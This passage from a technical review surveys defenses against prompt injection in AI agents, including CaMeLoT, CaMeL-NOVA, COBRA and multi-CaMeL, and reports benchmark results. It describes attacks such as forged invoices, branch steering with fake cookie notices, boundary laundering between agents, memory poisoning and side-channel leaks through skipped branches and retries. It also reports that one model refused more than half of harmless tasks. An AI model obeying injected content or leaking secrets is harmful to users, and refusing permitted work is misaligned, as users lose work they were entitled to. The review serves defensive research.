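This gives up some of CaMeL's guarantee. Xiang and colleagues accept that a model in the security path rules out a complete formal guarantee. They compare the agent to a human assistant, who may fall for a good phishing email but won't obey a random social media post. They aim to make easy attacks fail and successful ones require substantial resources, which is well short of the proof Willison asks for.

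An attacker may also still be able to fool the restricted judge. The proposed change may contain text or values that the attacker chose, and an attacker who knows what the judge will see can make a bad address look plausible. Xiang and colleagues don't test how often that would work. Their examples give good support to their argument that fixed plans lose useful work, but their claim that a restricted judge can safely recover it has yet to be shown.

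### Checking the whole plan before it runs

CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps CaMeL's fixed plan and checks it more thoroughly. CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time as the program runs. It has no natural way to express a rule about a whole sequence of calls, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed". It may also detect a forbidden action only at the last step, when it has already run all the earlier ones.

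CaMeLoT examines the program after the privileged model has written it and before any tool runs. It turns the program into a diagram of states, one for each point the program can reach, with arrows for the possible next steps. Labels on each state show which tool the program is calling, which tools it has already called and which arguments come from untrusted data. At a loop, the diagram allows another round or an exit, so it stays finite however often the loop repeats.

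A standard tool called a model checker then tests every path through the diagram against the rules. The rules are in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens always, eventually or before something else. Two of them look like this in slightly simplified form:

```
AG( send_money → not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted) )

A[ not isolate_host  U  confirm_host ]
```

AG means "at every point on every path", so the first rule forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. This is the stricter payment rule, which would stop the inflated flower bill but also block legitimate repayments of the same kind. The U in the second rule means "until", so an agent that handles security alerts may not cut a computer off from the network until it has confirmed that it has the right computer.

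If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker produces an example path that breaks it. CaMeLoT translates the example into plain language and sends it to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. This happens before the agent reads any outside data, so the repair doesn't open the agent to attack. For the same reason, the repair can't address surprises that appear only while the agent is running, such as the one-time passwords in AgentDyn.

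The team first measured how much of CaMeL's protection such a check could reproduce. The check could fully express 22 of the 28 policies for AgentDojo's tools. The other six depend on facts unknown before the program runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file, so CaMeL still has to enforce them. Excluding 22 tasks in which both systems allowed a plan that didn't do its job, CaMeLoT and CaMeL made the same decision in 59 of 75 cases. CaMeLoT let through 9 plans that CaMeL did not, and CaMeL completed 7 that CaMeLoT did not. The test contained no attacks, and the team had switched off repairs of rule violations, so it doesn't show whether CaMeLoT recovers any lost utility.

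The next experiment tested rules about sequences. The team wrote one safe plan for a security analyst's agent and seven unsafe variants, each of which broke a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one that involved untrusted data. The team had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express, so the experiment was more a demonstration of CaMeLoT than a comparison of the two systems.

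They then tested four plans that a model had written in response to careless requests. In one, the user says that time is short and tells the agent to skip the required approval. CaMeLoT caught all four plans, while CaMeL caught none. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't block such plans, but a company may well want its own rules to override a hurried employee's request.

CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request to check that the plan does what the user wanted. A model picks from a fixed list of rule types, such as "this action must come before that one", and ordinary code turns its choices into formulas. On AgentDojo, CaMeLoT identified exactly the right set of required actions for 85 of the 97 tasks. For the other 12, the derived rules may require too much or too little, so a company could hardly rely on them without review.

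CaMeLoT treats a value as untrusted whenever it can't establish the value's source in advance, so it sometimes rejects safe plans. Nikolaou and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, because a false alarm often requires only one more attempt at writing the plan. CaMeLoT doesn't reduce the work of writing policies. Someone still has to decide that approval must come before isolation, and now also has to express that rule in temporal logic.

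## Attacks and leaks outside CaMeL's guarantee

An attacker who can't add an action to CaMeL's plan can still put false information in a document the agent reads, or influence which branch of the plan the agent follows. Other weaknesses appear in handoffs between agents and in the tracking of tags.

### False content

An attack on the data flow doesn't need a hidden instruction. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. The agent pays it as asked, and a detector trained to spot malicious commands would miss the attack.

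False content can also do harm without a tool call, for example if a user books a hotel because the agent quoted a planted review.

Garby and colleagues argue that attacks like these show a general limit of information-flow defenses, which judge data by its source and destination. Their evidence is that four systems failed on the same few AgentDojo cases: CaMeL, Microsoft's FIDES, their own Randori, and TACIT, which checks an agent's code before running it. CaMeL and Randori both failed on the forged payment request, and CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT all failed on the quoted hotel review. This overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all four systems were tested on the same benchmark.

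The argument doesn't depend on the count. Suppose a user tells the agent to make the payment specified in a file. A genuine request and a forged one would come from the same file, carry the same tags and lead to the same kind of tool call, so a rule based on tags has to allow both or block both. Telling them apart requires judging what the text means, and CaMeL's design avoids relying on that judgment.

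A system can still limit how much a false value can do. In an example from Garby and colleagues, an agent sorts an incoming email into one of a few fixed categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The attacker may get the email into the wrong category but can't add words to the subject line. With *n* categories, the attacker controls at most log₂ *n* bits, or three bits for eight categories. A fixed list of values doesn't help with a new supplier's bank account number, which could be almost any number.

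### Choices within the plan

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that look at screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it must plan in advance for cookie notices, missing buttons and failed clicks. In the adapted system, CaMeL-NOVA, the plan calls the quarantined model to describe the screen, then chooses a branch by comparing that description with an expected state. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

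CaMeL-NOVA kept up to 57 percent of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. That figure is generous because it counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. By that measure, the system solved 62 of the 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. On the first attempt it solved 31, or 28 percent. Outside a benchmark, repeated attempts are also risky, because a failed one may already have sent a message or deleted a file.

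An attacker can exploit these branches. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, deceptive content on the screen leads the quarantined model to report something false, and the agent follows a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. For example, many plans include a step that closes any cookie notice, so an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can lead the agent to click through to the attacker's website. Control-flow integrity still holds because the click was already in the plan. Steering an agent into a harmful bank transfer would be harder because it would require several false reports that fit one particular plan.

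CaMeL's security policies don't work well for clicks. A call that sends an email includes the recipient, subject and text, so a rule can check each of them. A click call includes only a position on the screen. Clicking the same position might open a preview on one page and confirm a payment on the next, and the call would be identical in both cases.

Foerster and colleagues therefore left policies out and tried two cross-checks. One compared the quarantined model's answer with the web page's underlying structure, and the other had a second model verify the answer. The first stopped some disguised advertisements but missed others. The second could not reliably tell fake cookie notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate work. Subtly altered images got past both. Adding the second model raised token use from 1.9 to 6.6 times that of an unprotected agent.

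### COBRA

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a different remedy, a system called COBRA that checks the web request a click produces. Unlike the click, the request often identifies the operation and its details.

Before the agent sees any web page, the privileged model writes a branching plan. For each branch, it limits the sites the agent may contact, the operations it may perform and the values it may send. These limits apply only while the agent is in that branch. The agent's web traffic passes through a proxy, which checks every request against the active limits. If a branch permits a price of $40, the proxy blocks a request that contains $80. COBRA checks calls to external tools in the same way.

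The team tested COBRA on its own benchmark, STEER-Bench, which has 101 tasks. Branch steering succeeded in 65 of 74 tests against CaMeL-NOVA (87.8 percent) and in 67 of the same 74 against an ordinary agent. So a fixed plan without policies gave almost no protection against these attacks. No attack succeeded in the 199 attack tests against COBRA, which kept 97 percent of benign utility. On four benchmarks from other groups, it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks.

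COBRA lost more utility on everyday work. With Claude Sonnet 5 as both planner and screen reader, it completed 39 percent of 361 desktop tasks, compared with 51 percent for an unprotected agent using the same model. That test used only COBRA's coarser web protection, which limits which sites an agent may contact but not what it does there.

The finer protection needs a description of each site's operations, which few websites publish and the user must approve. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, COBRA without site descriptions stopped the five attacks that sent a request to another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the user was already on. With descriptions, it stopped all 19. Two further attacks depended on the wording of a permitted message, which COBRA can't judge. The team also built a crawler that drafts site descriptions. Its drafts covered every necessary operation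 for 18 of 25 website tasks, but people still have to review them.

COBRA's proxies can't check some important values because they never appear in a request. For example, a shop's checkout request may contain only item numbers, so the proxy can't check the total shown on the screen. The proxies also don't inspect mail sent by a desktop program or files written directly to disk. The privileged model can also set the wrong limits. In 30 cases that the team checked by hand, it set them correctly in 28, too strictly in one and too loosely in another.

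COBRA doesn't solve the problem of false content either. It limits what a wrongly chosen branch can do but doesn't establish that the observation behind the choice was true. When a task lacks a critical value, such as a delivery address, COBRA can ask the user for it before starting. In a test with 11 such tasks, it completed 10 when a simulated user supplied the value, but none when the user told it to rely on a stored record, even though the record was genuine.

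### Boundaries between agents

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in October 2026 that this assumption fails when agents give each other work, because an agent treats another agent's message as its user's request.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe an attack they call boundary laundering. In their example, a coordinating agent has two helpers, one that reads a database and one that sends notifications. The user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but an attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator both handle the text as untrusted data, so their plans don't change. The coordinator then puts the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treats the instruction as part of a trusted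 request and adds an email that sends the applicants' details to the attacker.

They also prove that if a system has at least two agents that can pass results to one another, and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, then some user request will cause untrusted data to enter an agent's instructions. Protecting each agent separately still helps against some attacks. In one setup, an attacker had to make the database agent itself open a private database, and CaMeL stopped all five attempts.

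Their fix, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data whenever one agent calls another. The message holds only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects the message if any part of it depends on a tool's output. Other values travel through a second channel with their tags attached. The receiving agent's program can use these values, but they never reach its privileged model.

The team tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with each agent protected separately and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successes without CaMeL were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none were against GPT-5.5. The 0.2 percent is about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, all by boundary laundering. Nine is a small number to judge the fix by, but the attacks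 came from a single-agent benchmark, and an attacker who targeted the boundary could succeed more often. The worked example and the proof are stronger reasons than these results to close the gap.

The table gives the share of MultiAgentDojo tasks that each model completed when there was no attack.

| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent protected | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
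| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Most of the loss comes from CaMeL itself, and the fix lowers scores by a further 1 to 16 percentage points. Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps recognizing the setting as a security test. Of the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 91 percent without CaMeL and 84 percent with either version. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered scores by 21.6 points on average and the fix lowered them by another 3.2. Some failures there involved false content without an attacker, when a helper couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, which the coordinator used without detecting the mismatch.

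Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests with security policies switched off, so the zero means that no attacker added an action. A false account number could still pass through the data channel into a payment the user wanted. Policies might stop it, but they would probably reduce utility further, as they did in the banking rerun.

An agent's memory creates a similar boundary between requests. In Girrens and Wang's example, the agent saves a poisoned invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed. If the planner reads the saved invoice, an instruction hidden in it can change Tuesday's plan. Their system, SPA, shows the planner only a description of each saved item and restores the item's original tags when the plan uses it. Attacks on SPA succeeded 0.2 percent of the time on their multi-request version of AgentDojo. The information-flow checks reduced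 utility from 62.5 to 35.3 percent, mainly because they blocked plans that used outside data in sensitive actions.

### Leaks in the tracking

CaMeL's policies depend on correct tags, and Garby and colleagues found cases in which the tags are wrong. Suppose an agent must not reveal whether a customer's bank balance is high. CaMeL blocks an email that the plan sends only if the balance is high, because sending it depends on the secret. But a program can also reveal the answer by skipping a step.

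Suppose a program sets a public variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret when the change happens. But if the balance is high, the program skips the change and the variable keeps its public tag, even though its value, still "yes", reveals that the balance is high. A policy that relies on the tag will let that value out. Computer scientists have known about this type of leak since the 1970s.

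An attacker can't easily exploit the skipped-branch flaw through an email, because an email can't change the plan. The privileged model would have to write the leaky pattern by accident, or because the user had pasted in a malicious request. Garby and colleagues demonstrate the flaw with small constructed programs, not with an attack on an everyday task. They also report that inserting an untrusted value into a longer text could make the result count as trusted, which seems more likely to matter in ordinary plans. Multi-CaMeL inherits the skipped-branch flaw because it is built on CaMeL's interpreter.

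Retries can make a small leak much larger. When a plan fails, CaMeL can try again, but the retry loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks tags. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt may depend on a secret, yet the next attempt starts with clean tags. Each attempt can therefore reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question, and fourteen answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN. Tallam and Miller's side-channel fixes address signals inside a run, so they would not by themselves extend tracking to the retry loop. Multi-CaMeL avoids the leak because it doesn't retry failed plans. Randori tests its plan with simulated tools until the code works, and only then runs it on real data.

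TACIT, described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), prevents the skipped-branch leak differently. It keeps secret data inside a wrapper and uses the Scala compiler to check all code that processes the data. That code may calculate with the secret but may not write a file or contact the network, and its result stays inside the wrapper. Code outside the wrapper can't branch on the secret at all. A program could also reveal information by crashing only for certain secret values, so TACIT turns errors into ordinary values that can also stay wrapped. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that malicious text can still influence what the agent tries to do within its permissions.

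### What the noninterference theorem guarantees

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, the programming language Randori runs in, to prove the absence of such leaks. They prove a property called noninterference, which means that if two runs differ only in their secret inputs, someone who sees only the public results should not be able to tell them apart.

Two complications make the exact statement harder. A language model's replies vary at random, so the theorem has to compare probabilities. It also allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes, a common concession in this field. Let μ(*q*) and ν(*q*) be the probabilities of a public result *q* in the two runs. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance that the program never finishes. The theorem guarantees a third set of probabilities, ω, which also adds up to at most 1, such that for every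 *q*:

```
μ(q) ≤ ω(q)   and   ν(q) ≤ ω(q)
```

This limits how far apart the public results can be. If d₁ and d₂ are the chances that the two runs never finish, then:

```
½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|  ≤  (d₁ + d₂) / 2
```

If both runs always finish, their public results have the same probability distribution. If one run fails to finish 2 percent of the time and the other 4 percent, the distance between the two distributions is at most 0.03.

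The proof constructs ω from an imaginary version of the program that skips any computation that depends on a secret. This version never uses the secret, so it gives the same probabilities in both cases. It also produces each public result at least as often as the real program does. The team checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The proof covers every program in LLMbda, including code that a model writes during a run. The team's proofs are about the same interpreter that runs Randori.

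None of this applies to CaMeL's own interpreter. Even in LLMbda, developers must tag their data sources correctly and put the right checks on sensitive tools. Its model also treats all data sources as part of the program, a simplification for an agent that uses outside services. When a plan endorses untrusted data, the theorem still protects secrets but doesn't keep false data out of a payment. Randori's two forged payments therefore don't contradict it.

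Noninterference is also stricter than control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that multi-CaMeL lets untrusted data choose between existing branches and so change what the agent visibly does, which noninterference would rule out.

*GIF* (2026) argues that this standard is too strict for language models. Any word in a model's input may slightly affect any later word, so a system that forbids all influence blocks too much. GIF instead measures how strongly small changes to a passage's internal representation shift the model's output, so that a policy can act only on large shifts. This might save some of the useful work that strict tags block, but it means accepting some leakage. LLMbda keeps the strict standard and lets a program read untrusted text in a temporary copy of the conversation, then discard the copy. The result still carries an untrusted tag, so if a plan needs to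 act on it, the choice is still between endorsing the value and giving up the task.
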